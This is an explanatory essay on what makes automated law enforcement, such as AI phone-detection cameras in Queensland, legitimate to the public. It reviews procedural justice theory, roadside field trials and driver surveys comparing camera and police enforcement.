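# What makes automated law enforcement by AI systems legitimate to the public

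## What makes law enforcement legitimate, and what is being automated?

Automated law enforcement uses a machine for at least one step of enforcement: detecting an offence, deciding who is liable, notifying that person, imposing a penalty, or physically intervening. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to find drivers holding phones, software to raise debts against people on benefits, and chatbots to take crime reports. Most research on why people accept enforcement concerns human police officers, who can listen, explain themselves and let someone off with a warning. How much of this research applies to a machine depends on what people found fair about the officers' conduct and which parts of the job the machine does.

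### One offence, enforced twice

When an officer pulls over a driver for holding a phone at the wheel, she gives him voice if she asks for his side before deciding anything and takes his answer into account. She shows neutrality if she decides by consistent rules and facts, without bias, and makes clear how she decided. She names the rule, says what she saw, and would have stopped anyone else doing the same. She shows respect if she treats him with courtesy and dignity and takes his rights seriously, for instance by telling him how to contest the fine. She conveys trustworthy motives if he believes she is serving the public rather than herself, such as by trying to prevent a crash rather than fill a quota.

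These four elements make up procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from the outcome. The driver may get the full fine and still think the process was fair. In *What Is Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with police or courts. He found that their idea of a fair process had several parts and strongly shaped how they judged the authorities. The parts also affect one another. The UNC School of Government's *Procedural Justice in Policing* describes how people, who can't observe an officer's motives, infer good ones when the officer listens and responds to their concerns. An officer who gives people no voice therefore loses some of their trust as well.

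In Queensland, Australia, the same driver may be fined without meeting anyone. Roadside cameras photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle, and AI software discards the images that show no suspected offence, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that staff at the private company that owns the cameras check each flagged photo, and two officials at the state revenue office then decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

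In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments (one photo can count twice, for the phone and for the seatbelt). It passed 2.7 million to the company's reviewers, who sent 137,000 on to the state, which issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew. The reviewers therefore rejected about 95 percent of the software's flags, which makes a flag closer to a tip-off than to a finding. Many of the rejected flags were presumably false positives, in which the system flags someone who broke no rule. The Audit Office treats the loose filter as a safeguard because it lets people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves.

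Of the four elements, the camera does best on neutrality because it applies the same filter to every car, although drivers have to take that on trust. Drivers get a voice only after the decision. In South Australia, which runs a similar scheme, the Government of South Australia's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a person can do after the notice arrives: seek a review, nominate another driver, or elect to be prosecuted. As for motives, Queensland's website explains that the state places cameras where phone use or missing seatbelts contributed to serious crashes, but drivers have to look up this explanation themselves.

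Bradford, Aston and colleagues (2022), in *‘Virtual policing’, trust and legitimacy*, make the same distinction. They think neutrality may suit machines particularly well, but doubt that a machine can show politeness, dignity and respect. If they are right, automation could improve neutrality but lose qualities that matter more to the public. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* reports that the public standing of American courts depended more on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about people than on voice and neutrality. Courts differ from traffic cameras, so surveys of drivers are a more direct test of how people weigh consistency against human contact.

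### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler's process-based model is the most influential explanation of why police should care about legitimacy even if drivers already put their phones down. In this model, people who think an authority made its decision fairly and treated them well come to see it as legitimate. *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* (Sunshine and Tyler, 2003) defines legitimacy as the feeling that an authority is "entitled to be deferred to and obeyed". People who feel this way also feel a duty to obey, which leads them to keep the law voluntarily, report crimes, and accept that the police should have discretion, the freedom to warn, excuse or penalise according to circumstances.

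Bradford and colleagues use group membership to explain why courteous treatment at a traffic stop would give a driver a sense of duty. Police officers represent a nation or a community, and someone they treat fairly learns that he belongs to it and is valued there. On this account, the driver has to see the officer as a moral agent who might share his values. He can't see a camera that way, and Bradford and colleagues leave open whether an institution can send the same message through software.

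The rival explanation of obedience is deterrence, which holds that people obey because they expect to be caught and punished, whatever they think of whoever catches them. Cameras fit this explanation well. Queensland's fixed cameras run day and night, so a driver who knows about them has good reason to put the phone away whether or not he thinks the state has the right to look into his car.

Sunshine and Tyler compared the two explanations in surveys of New Yorkers. They mailed the first in 2001 and got 586 replies, a response rate of 22 percent. Legitimacy and the perceived risk of being caught both predicted whether people said they kept the law, with similar coefficients of 0.22 and 0.18. A coefficient here is roughly how closely two answers go together once the other factors are held constant, with 0 meaning not at all. In a telephone survey of 1,653 people in 2002, the coefficients were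 0.14 and 0.06. Even with demographic factors added, these models accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in compliance.

This is thin support for the claim that legitimacy matters more than fear. The evidence linking procedural justice to legitimacy is stronger. Procedural justice predicted legitimacy with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.35, more strongly than police performance or fairness in distributing police services did, while the perceived risk of being caught did not predict it. If that carries over to cameras, a state that makes drivers more certain of a fine may get more compliance without persuading anyone that the fine is rightful. Sunshine and Tyler also warn that they asked all their questions at one point in time, so law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Only experiments, such as trials in which officers follow a script for fair treatment, can show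 whether views of the police affect compliance or the reverse.

### A rival definition

The criminologist Justice Tankebe objects to the middle step in Tyler's chain. Someone may feel bound to obey the police because he sees no alternative, and a researcher who records that feeling as legitimacy has mistaken resignation for consent. *Legitimating practices* (Huq, Jackson and Trinkner, 2016) discusses this as the problem of "dull compulsion". The problem is serious for Tyler's surveys because he measures legitimacy partly by asking people about their duty to obey, along with their trust in the institution.

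*Beyond Procedural Justice* (Bottoms and Tankebe, 2012) starts instead from whether people recognise a power-holder's right to rule. It borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Hostage-takers exercise naked power and claim no right to it. A de facto authority claims the right, but its audience has not accepted the claim. A legitimate authority claims the right and its audience accepts the claim. If everyone paid a camera programme's fines but nobody thought them proper, the programme would be a de facto authority, and payment records alone could not distinguish it from a legitimate one.

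What, then, do people recognise when they recognise a right to rule? Tankebe (2013), in *Viewing Things Differently*, gives four components:

- lawfulness: the police themselves keep to the law
- procedural fairness: they decide fairly and treat people well
- distributive fairness: they share out their services and burdens fairly between groups
- effectiveness: they do the job, which for the police means controlling crime

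Tankebe treats lawfulness, distributive fairness, procedural fairness and effectiveness as the components of police legitimacy, whereas Tyler treats them as possible causes of it. Tankebe also treats the duty to obey as a possible result of legitimacy rather than part of its definition. In data from London, he found that legitimacy defined this way predicted willingness to cooperate with the police, both directly and through a felt duty to obey. The National Academies' *Developing Policing Practices that Build Legitimacy* (2022) adopts the same four components as its pillars.

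The choice of definition changes what a survey measures. One driver might think the phone cameras are lawful, accurate, evenly spread and fairly run, but deny that a machine can oblige him to do anything. Another might think they are a badly placed tax but that drivers must obey them anyway. The first driver would score well above the second on Tankebe's scale and below him on a scale based only on duty. Tyler's mixture of duty and trust would give a result somewhere in between.

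Effectiveness matters even more for machines, because accuracy may well be a camera's best selling point. Tankebe's definition of legitimacy includes effectiveness, so drivers who come to believe that a camera works better are also rating it as more legitimate. Under Tyler's definition, whether effectiveness affects legitimacy at all is an empirical question, and in New York the effect was only modest. The same programme could therefore score well on Tankebe's scale and poorly on Tyler's. Statistics can't be used to decide between the definitions, because four sets of answers can be distinct but correlated whether they measure parts of legitimacy or its causes.

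Huq and colleagues propose avoiding some of these problems by asking people whether they feel a *moral* duty to obey, which is meant to screen out fear and helplessness, and whether the police act in line with their own ideas of right and wrong. The second question leaves open which values people apply. One candidate they add is "bounded authority", the sense that police stay out of parts of life where they do not belong. This may matter more than courtesy when a camera is aimed through a windscreen.

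Researchers on automated enforcement have not agreed on what legitimacy consists of. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy*, applied Tankebe's model to 1,168 Australian drivers but counted obligation to obey as a fifth component of legitimacy, even though Tankebe wanted to separate the two. Comparing "legitimacy" across camera studies therefore requires first checking the questions used to measure it.

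### Believing in an authority and being right to

All these scales, including Tankebe's, measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has the right to enforce rules and ought to be obeyed. Tankebe's "lawfulness", for example, measures whether people believe the authority acts lawfully. Deserved legitimacy depends on whether the authority actually meets standards that justify the belief, such as being lawful and accountable. Bottoms and Tankebe take a similar distinction from the political philosopher Wilfried Hinsch, and note its awkward consequence that an institution can have public approval while an observer has good grounds to call it highly unjust. Tyler stressed on a University of Virginia School of Law podcast that his own account is "not a normative model". It describes what people respond to, and a manipulative police force could in principle use it just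 as an honest one could.

People can easily trust automated enforcement that doesn't deserve it, or distrust enforcement that does, because they see so little of how it works. Queensland's public web page describes the image going from the software to the revenue office and omits the company's reviewers, who reject most of the flags. The Queensland Audit Office also found that the transport department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment, although state policy had required one for a year. A driver could trust the cameras without knowing about the missing assessment, or distrust them without knowing about the three people who may have looked at his photograph. Asking him would reveal his opinion of the cameras, but someone has to audit them to learn whether they deserve his trust.

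### Five steps of enforcement

Systems called "automated" differ widely in how much the machine does across five steps. Detecting means picking out a possible offence, and deciding means concluding that a person committed it and should face consequences. Notifying means telling that person. Penalising means imposing the fine, debt or licence points, and physically intervening means stopping, blocking or restraining someone. The table compares five kinds of system, in their typical form, on these steps.

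| System | Detect | Decide | Notify | Penalise | Physically intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | Machine | Largely machine: speed against limit | Standard notice | Set fine; a court if contested | No |
| AI phone camera (Australia) | Machine | People | Standard notice | Set fine, after human review | No |
| Benefit-debt system | Machine, from records | Machine, in the most automated schemes | Machine | Demand for repayment | No |
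| Police chatbot | Takes reports from the public | People | Possible | People | No |
| Patrol robot | Machine, through cameras and sensors | Usually people | Possible, by loudspeaker | People | Possible, since it has a body |

Two of these fit the scheme awkwardly. A benefit debt is formally money owed rather than a punishment, though the difference is slight for someone who never owed it. The chatbots that Bradford and colleagues describe in British policing mostly serve victims and witnesses, so they contribute to the first step without confronting a suspect. An AI enforcement agent is a system that deals with people directly while enforcing rules. A chatbot that told people about their own offences and answered their objections would be one, as would a patrol robot that issued warnings.

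People keep most control at the deciding step, which is where phone cameras and benefit-debt systems differ. When New South Wales switched on its phone cameras in 2019, Information Age's *Phone detection cameras switched on in NSW* contrasted them with Robodebt, an Australian federal scheme that had issued automated debt notices, because trained staff would verify each camera image before a fine went out. People also write the rules, choose the sites and set the fine amounts beforehand, and they hear appeals afterwards. They still control almost all use of physical force.

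Automation has also moved discretion away from the roadside. An officer who stops a driver can let him off with a warning after hearing his explanation. The New South Wales government instead sent only warning letters to every driver caught in the first three months, and after that issued fines of 344 Australian dollars and five demerit points. Queensland's two officials can still drop a case, but they are judging a photograph, and no one hears the driver's explanation unless he disputes the fine.

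## Does fair treatment by police make people obey the law?

The effect of a fair hearing on people determines whether it matters that no one hears a driver's explanation. Tyler's model predicts that drivers who get a fair hearing will think better of the stop and of the police in general, and will be more likely to obey the law afterwards. Field trials have tested parts of this model by having some officers follow a script for fair treatment while others work as usual. The scripts usually improve opinions of the stop, but their effect on opinions of the police is less consistent. The roadside trials relied on surveys, which can't show what drivers did afterwards.

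### Forty seconds at a breath test

The best-known trial, reported in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012), took place at random breath tests in the Brisbane area in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside operations to either the usual procedure or a script covering all four elements of procedural justice. The usual procedure took only about 20 seconds, in which an officer waved the driver over, briefly explained the roadblock, gave instructions for the test and let the driver go.

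CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a profile in the US Justice Department's database of crime programmes, gives examples of what officers did at the 30 sites with the script:

- neutrality: they told drivers that they were stopping cars at random
- trustworthy motives: they explained their concern that drunk drivers would hurt themselves or others
- voice: they asked drivers about their own ways of preventing crime and for suggestions about policing
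- respect: they thanked drivers for their time and for their efforts to obey traffic laws

Officers had a ten-minute briefing and a cue card, and a supervisor checked that they covered everything. Ferris and Mazerolle report in *Random Breath Tests (RBT)* that the script doubled the length of a test to 40 seconds and added about 50 cents to its 6-dollar cost.

The trial gave drivers a rather limited voice, because their thoughts on crime prevention had no bearing on whether they passed the breath test. A breathalyser produced the result while the officer treated the driver courteously, so in this respect the trial is closer to automated enforcement than most traffic stops are.

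Officers gave drivers 21,000 surveys to post back, and researchers received 2,762 of them, or 13.2 percent. Drivers who had heard the script rated the stop as fairer and were more satisfied with the officer. The difference in satisfaction was 0.18 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. These drivers also reported slightly more compliance (0.07), but this measured whether they did what the officer told them during the stop, not whether they later drove drunk.

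Drivers who heard the script were more likely to report that the stop had changed their views on drink-driving (18 percent against 15) and on the police (17.4 percent against 12.5). But the survey asked only whether their views had changed, so, as CrimeSolutions points out, the direction of the change is unclear. Ferris and Mazerolle's policy brief states that 24 percent of drivers who heard the script changed their attitude to drink-driving. That figure is probably a mistake, because the odds of reporting a change were 24 percent higher with the script, while the share of drivers who reported one was only three percentage points higher.

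*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013) reported a clearer result from the same trial on views of the police in general. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as more legitimate.

### Speeding drivers and reluctant officers

In *The Impact of Procedurally-Just Policing on Citizen Perceptions of Police*, Sahin, Braga and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of fair treatment on 458 drivers in Adana, Turkey, whom traffic officers had stopped for speeding. This was a harder test than a random breath test, where most people have done nothing wrong. Drivers who received the procedurally just treatment had a better opinion of the stop than drivers who received the usual treatment. Their opinion of traffic officers in general did not reliably improve, and the researchers warned against expecting much lasting change from a single good encounter.

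CrimeSolutions' *Procedurally-Just Policing Experiment* rates the Turkish programme "Ineffective", whereas the Queensland one is rated "Promising". The trials differ less than these ratings suggest, since drivers in both places viewed the stop more favourably.

*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a replication in Scotland that had worse results. The researchers matched Scotland's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to try the new approach during a Christmas road safety campaign. Scottish police can't breath-test drivers at random, so these stops were longer and more varied than in the original trial, with checks of lights and tyres. Many officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease. They also disliked using a script, so the researchers gave them a card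 of key messages to work into the conversation and a leaflet to hand out.

Drivers' ratings of the fairness of the stop rose in the units that carried on as usual and stayed roughly flat in the units with the card. Satisfaction also fell in the card units relative to the others, but both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level, and 6.6 percent of drivers returned the survey. The new approach had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy. At least 80 percent of respondents answered each question about the stop positively, which left little room for improvement.

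For *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016), MacQueen and Bradford held group interviews with 55 officers from the units that were supposed to use the card, to find out what had happened. In nine of the ten units, a written briefing about flexible messages had become a spoken order to hand out the leaflet and survey and follow the card as a script. Officers in the tenth did not remember seeing the card at all. One officer looked at the script and decided, "I'm not doing that." Others tried it, felt awkward and gave up. Some took it as an accusation that they had been talking to the public wrongly for years.

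This is weak evidence against fair treatment, since drivers may not have received any more of it than usual. But if that were the only problem, the two groups should have had similar results. MacQueen and Bradford think the officers' annoyance may have affected how they dealt with drivers. A machine would not get annoyed at having to follow a script, but it could still have another problem the researchers raise, that the right words may do little good if they are delivered poorly.

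In the newest roadside trial, *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)*, Sahin, Caplan and colleagues (2025) checked more carefully than earlier researchers whether officers followed the procedural justice script. Eighteen volunteer officers in Atlantic City and Pleasantville, New Jersey, stopped 1,423 drivers and drew a card each time to determine whether to use the script. The researchers then used language models to compare body-camera transcripts with the script, and confirmed that what officers said differed between the two kinds of stop.

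Surveyors approached drivers right after the stop, and 55 percent completed the survey. Drivers who got the new scripted treatment scored higher on trust in the police, the legitimacy of the stop, willingness to cooperate and a felt duty to obey, with effects between 0.17 and 0.22. These gains are small, partly because drivers were already very positive without the script. On a five-point scale, the legitimacy of the stop averaged 4.88 with the script and 4.79 without it.

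Besides the script, the treatment included crash statistics and maps, which officers cited to explain why they were enforcing the limit at that spot, and a code that let drivers watch the footage of their own stop. The trial can't separate the effect of this evidence from that of courtesy, which is unfortunate because an automated system could easily supply the evidence. The researchers also write that their protocol improves compliance with police directives, but they measured how obliged drivers felt to obey, minutes after meeting an officer.

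Timing may help explain why New Jersey found an effect on trust in the police where Scotland did not, since a pleasant conversation with an officer may improve people's opinion of the police only briefly. Still, a single contact can have a larger effect than the traffic trials suggest. *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* reports that brief door-to-door visits by officers, with no enforcement involved, substantially improved residents' attitudes toward the police. A camera programme has no obvious equivalent, since its only contact with most drivers is a fine.

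### Fewer arrests and less recorded crime

Police forces seem able to train officers to treat people fairly, despite Scotland's trouble with delivery. *Shaping police officer mindsets and behaviors* (Canales, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, in which training in procedural justice improved both the officers' views of policing and their conduct in the field.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) also examined crime in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They randomly assigned 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to one of two groups of officers for nine months. Half of the 28 officers took a five-day course in procedural justice and were encouraged to build trust as well as reduce crime. The other half concentrated on reducing crime.

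Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They recorded more procedurally just behaviour (an effect of 0.39) and less disrespect (0.51) from the trained officers. The trained officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests than the others, after adjusting for arrests made before the trial.

Residents of their streets became less likely, relative to residents elsewhere, to think that the police harassed people (0.47) or used too much force (0.34). But they did not come to see the police as more procedurally just or more legitimate. The researchers used one-tailed tests for the survey, which detect a change only in the expected direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the result for force would narrowly miss the 5 percent threshold for significance.

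During the trial, recorded crime was 14 percent lower on the trained officers' streets than on the others, after adjusting for earlier crime. This is encouraging, because some critics had argued that softer policing would let crime rise. However, a crime enters these records only when an officer writes it up, and officers who arrest fewer people may also write fewer reports. Calls from the public avoid that problem, but they differed by only about 9 percent, which could easily be due to chance. In defence of their result, Weisburd and colleagues note that the fall in recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. After the trial, the gap in recorded crime shrank to 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

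Even if crime really did fall, Tyler's model doesn't explain the drop well, because residents' belief in police legitimacy did not rise. Weisburd and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not support the model. They suggest that this belief may not have risen because residents kept meeting untrained officers who answered emergency calls. The trained officers supplied only about half of the policing on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about 60 percent in Houston.

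### Correlation and cause

*Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) argues that nobody has yet shown that fairer treatment by the police leads people to obey the law. Much of the evidence comes from surveys like those in New York, which show correlation rather than cause. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) notes that researchers have often treated the link between fairness and legitimacy as causal. The effect could run the other way, if people who already respect the police see the same traffic stop as fairer. Upbringing could also account for both the respect and the perceived fairness.

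The links are weaker at the end of the chain that matters most for compliance. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies and found these average correlations:

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 |

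In a single model of perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance, fairness had a weak direct link with compliance. That link was no longer significant when the analysis included only longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. The links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained significant.

This partly supports Tyler, in whose model fairness works through legitimacy. But following people over time doesn't rule out other causes, and some results don't fit his model well. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long histories of delinquency. Their belief in the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19. In that group, respect for authority seems to have come before the sense of fair treatment. Walters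 and Bolger also cite a 2013 review of police programmes, which found gains in satisfaction, compliance and cooperation but none in legitimacy.

Even if the whole chain is causal, a driver whose sense of fairness rose by one standard deviation (a typical gap between one person and the average) would become only about 0.07 standard deviations more law-abiding (0.47 × 0.14). A script that raised perceived fairness by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as the Queensland and New Jersey scripts raised satisfaction and trust, would improve compliance by roughly 0.014 standard deviations. A trial would need something like 80,000 drivers in each group to detect that reliably. The lack of a proven effect on behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there is none, but any effect of one short encounter is probably tiny. Even a tiny effect might be worth 50 cents a driver in Queensland, where police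 run nearly four million breath tests a year.

Tyler responded to an earlier version of the critique in 2017. According to Nagin and Telep, he thought they were complaining that no randomised experiment had shown a fall in crime. They say their more basic objection is that people's opinions of the police build up over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, so one or two encounters can't be expected to change them much. The results from Adana and the hot spots fit this account. The door-to-door visits fit it less well, since a few minutes with a friendly officer made a substantial difference.

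Nagin and Telep also doubt that politer policing would prevent many predatory crimes, such as robbery, because laws against them have a lasting legitimacy that doesn't depend on the police. This argument is weaker for traffic rules, since a driver's willingness to put his phone away at a red light may depend more on what he thinks of whoever made the rule. Many of the offences for which governments have automated enforcement are of this kind. Researchers in Queensland have tested fair treatment of speeding drivers both by letter and at the roadside.

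Nagin and Telep still want the police to practice procedural justice. They think treating people fairly has social value whether or not it reduces crime, though they add that researchers have yet to demonstrate that value either.

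## Do drivers see cameras as fairer than police officers?

Many drivers call speed cameras unfair, even though a camera measures every car against the same threshold, while the officers in these trials could be warm or curt. This suggests that drivers care about more than neutrality. In the most direct comparison so far, Australian drivers rated police officers slightly higher than cameras, mainly because they expected an officer to listen and be polite. People who expect a biased or hostile stop are more likely to prefer the camera.

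### Too impartial

The criminologist Helen Wells studied this question in Britain, where cameras detected 91 percent of the just under two million speeding offences that the authorities processed in 2004 (Cooper, 2010, *Mechanical Law Enforcement*). For *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop* (2008), Wells analysed internet forums about speed enforcement and held focus groups with 29 drivers, including two groups of convicted drivers and two of people who drove for a living. She also sat in on 20 sessions of a speed awareness course, which some drivers could attend instead of taking a fine and penalty points.

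Many of these drivers complained that cameras were too impartial, neutral and consistent. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a driver is guilty whether or not he meant to speed. A camera therefore catches both someone who drifts over the limit on an empty road and someone who races past a school. The drivers wanted to talk to an officer who could tell the two apart. They assumed that officers charge only people who pose a serious danger.

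As Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) summarise Wells's findings in *Camera or cop*, drivers took respect to mean having their circumstances and driving ability considered. Respect in this sense conflicts with neutrality, another element of procedural justice, because a neutral enforcer ignores who the driver is. In a passage that Cooper quotes, Wells concluded that a system's legitimacy depends on "its ability to demonstrate discrimination where appropriate". A more accurate camera would not have satisfied these drivers, because they objected to whom it caught rather than to how well it measured.

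Wells (2008) also offers a less flattering explanation in *Hands up who's a better than average driver?*, which cites the statistic that 80 percent of drivers think they are better than average. A speed limit is meant for the average driver in average conditions, so most people assume it is meant for worse drivers than them. When the notice arrives a couple of weeks later, they know they got home without hurting anyone. This might explain why so many drivers resented their own tickets even though the government reported that 70 to 90 percent supported cameras as a road safety tool, since the protection they wanted was from other people's driving.

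According to *Getting around and getting on* (Wells, 2015), the public broadly accepts closed-circuit television because most people picture it watching street criminals, whereas speed cameras catch people who think of themselves as law-abiding. *Individualism and identity* (Wells and Wills, 2009) traces drivers' sense of injustice to the clash between how they see themselves and how the state sees them.

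Wells's methods are good for finding out why drivers object, but they make it hard to know how many feel this way. Forums about speed enforcement probably attract people with a grievance, and she deliberately recruited convicted drivers. The system was less rigid than these drivers made out. According to Cooper, police guidelines suggested issuing tickets only from 10 percent plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. But everybody got this leniency, so no driver could feel that an official had looked at his case and decided to let him off.

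Some of the disrespect came from people rather than cameras. In the Northumbria police area, the notice asking a vehicle's registered keeper who had been driving came with a leaflet that called speeding "an incredibly stupid thing to do". Cooper objects that the authorities sent this before they knew who the driver was or had heard his explanation. A camera programme could drop such a leaflet without hiring any officers.

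### Young drivers and neutrality

Other drivers seem to value the impartiality that Wells's drivers disliked. In a study described by Truelove and colleagues, Bates, Allen and Watson surveyed 237 young Queensland drivers about mobile speed cameras and point-to-point cameras, which work out a car's average speed between two places. Of the four elements of procedural justice, only neutrality was related to how often the drivers said they sped. Those who thought the cameras were more neutral reported speeding less.

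Truelove and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers see consistent treatment as fair. That may be right, but young people who seldom speed may think better of the cameras because they have fewer tickets to resent. The survey also can't show whether these drivers would have preferred to deal with an officer.

In a later study by Bates and other colleagues, young Australian drivers thought that police officers let them have their say, respected them and had trustworthy motives, but did not treat them neutrally. They believed that officers took account of a provisional licence plate, the type of car, and whether the driver was male. None of these affects whether a speed camera catches a driver. Wells's drivers wanted officers to have discretion because they expected to benefit from it, but a young man with provisional plates may expect an officer to use it against him, which could be a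 reason for him to prefer a camera.

### Phone camera or traffic officer

In 2022, Australian drivers received 312,945 fines from cameras and 49,397 from police for using a phone at the wheel. Truelove and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two kinds of enforcement for this offence. They interviewed 26 Queensland police officers by telephone and separately surveyed 292 drivers.

The officers said they asked drivers why they had been on the phone, in case there was an emergency. One described a driver who claimed his mother-in-law had just died. When the officer asked for her name and the hospital, the driver replied, "nah just give me the ticket". Even a true excuse might not have helped him much, because several officers said they had to issue a fine. They said their force treats phone use as a "life or death" offence and does not let them give warnings for it. Others used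 some discretion, for example when a driver was checking a map in a traffic jam.

These officers are less lenient than the ones Wells's drivers had in mind, though the country and the offence are different. A driver in Queensland can explain himself but is usually fined anyway. This is closer to the scripted breath tests in Brisbane, where drivers also got a polite hearing that did not affect the result.

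Officers objected that with cameras, nobody could ask the driver about an emergency before the fine went out, and some worried about misleading photos. None of them mentioned respect when discussing cameras. Their views help explain what happens at the roadside, but they were comparing themselves with a machine that does part of their job, so they are hardly neutral judges of which is fairer.

Drivers in the survey imagined being fined for holding a phone, once by an officer and once by a camera, and rated how likely they were to be treated in various ways. Because each driver rated both, the effect size (d) in this table is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from driver to driver.

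| What drivers rated | Which scored higher | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Police | 0.34 |
| Politeness | Police | 0.32 |
| Listening | Police | 0.30 |
| Confidence in the decision | Police | 0.30 |
| Fairness | Police | 0.22 |
| Voice | No significant difference | |
| Trustworthy motives | No significant difference | |

These differences are fairly small. On a five-point scale, fairness averaged 4.12 for police and 3.87 for cameras, so the typical driver expected a fair process from either. The gaps in respect and politeness were larger, so drivers seem to have expected the camera process to be colder than a traffic stop but not much less fair.

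The result for voice is odd, since people can talk to an officer but not to a camera. Truelove and colleagues suggest that many drivers didn't know an officer would let them explain, because so few had been caught using a phone. The result may also reflect the survey's separate questions about voice and being listened to, which voice normally includes. Drivers saw a difference only in being listened to. They may have thought that anyone can dispute a camera fine afterwards, but that an officer is more likely to pay attention.

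Drivers showed no difference in how much they trusted the motives behind camera and police enforcement, which counts against the idea that they see cameras as a money-making scheme and officers as public servants. The officers feared that the public would see the cameras as a way to raise revenue, but drivers suspect that police fines serve this purpose too.

This survey has several limitations. Only three of the 292 drivers had ever received a phone fine from a camera, and only six had received one from an officer, so nearly everyone was guessing. Participants were recruited through social media, university mailing lists and a sign-up system for first-year psychology students, and 64 percent were women. The answers date from 2021 and 2022, and Australians have since had several years to get used to the cameras.

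It isn't clear whether asking people to guess their reactions would bias the results toward cameras or officers. Most drivers who returned the survey in the Scottish trial were positive about their stop, so real officers may make a better impression than imaginary ones. Drivers might also react worse to a real camera fine than to an imaginary one, particularly if they can't remember the journey. Surveying people who have just received a camera fine would be more informative than asking another group to imagine getting one.

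### Visible and hidden cameras

Drivers' views of cameras also depend on how the authorities use them. For *Driver perceptions of police speed enforcement*, Soole, Lennon and Watson (2008) held seven focus groups with 39 Queensland drivers. The drivers preferred ordinary police patrols to cameras and said patrols did more to slow them down. They were willing to support cameras if the cameras were in plain view and the police were open about how they chose the sites. Several doubted the official explanation that cameras went where crashes had happened. One woman said there had never been an accident at the spot near her home where she kept seeing cameras.

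At the time of these discussions, Queensland had no fixed speed cameras. Uniformed police officers operated the mobile ones, so the lack of a person on the spot can't explain the drivers' complaints. They objected to being tricked, and some of their anger was at police who hid in bushes or behind bus shelters.

Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios surveyed 1,168 Australian drivers about the distributive fairness of visible and hidden speed cameras, with questions such as whether people caught by them usually get the outcome they deserve. Visible cameras averaged 2.78 on a four-point scale and hidden ones 2.50 (d = 0.34). The difference in perceived effectiveness was much larger, at 4.50 for visible cameras and 2.86 for hidden ones on a seven-point scale (d = 0.75).

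A driver doing 70 in a 60 zone breaks the same rule and pays the same fine whether the camera is visible or hidden. If drivers cared only about consistent treatment, they should have rated the two kinds of camera equally. They may feel that a visible camera gives them a fair chance to slow down, although the survey did not ask for their reasons.

Drivers may be wrong about how well cameras work. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios review earlier research in which the effect of visible mobile cameras on speed disappeared within 1,500 metres. In another trial, the authorities replaced visible cameras with hidden ones and put up signs warning that hidden cameras might be operating in the area. Speeding, crashes and deaths fell, and the improvement lasted for the following two years. Hiding cameras may therefore save lives but seem less fair to drivers. A general warning seems a sensible compromise,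 because it tells drivers about the cameras without telling them where they can speed without being caught.

In the survey, 61 percent of drivers had used technology that shows where cameras are, such as Google Maps or Waze. They reported speeding more often than other drivers and felt less of a duty to obey the speeding law. They also rated hidden cameras as less fair and less effective, but their views of visible cameras did not differ significantly from those of other drivers. The apps might have changed their attitudes, or people who like to speed and dislike hidden cameras might be keener to use the apps.

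The same survey raises doubts about how much any of these opinions affect driving. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios tested which views predicted how often people said they exceeded the speed limit, both by any amount and by 10 km/h or more. The only aspects of legitimacy that reliably predicted this were a felt duty to obey the speeding law (coefficients of 0.24 to 0.29) and what they called lawfulness (0.13 to 0.16). People who scored higher on either reported less speeding. Views on the procedural fairness of speed cameras did not predict speeding, and neither did views on the distributive fairness or effectiveness of visible or hidden cameras.

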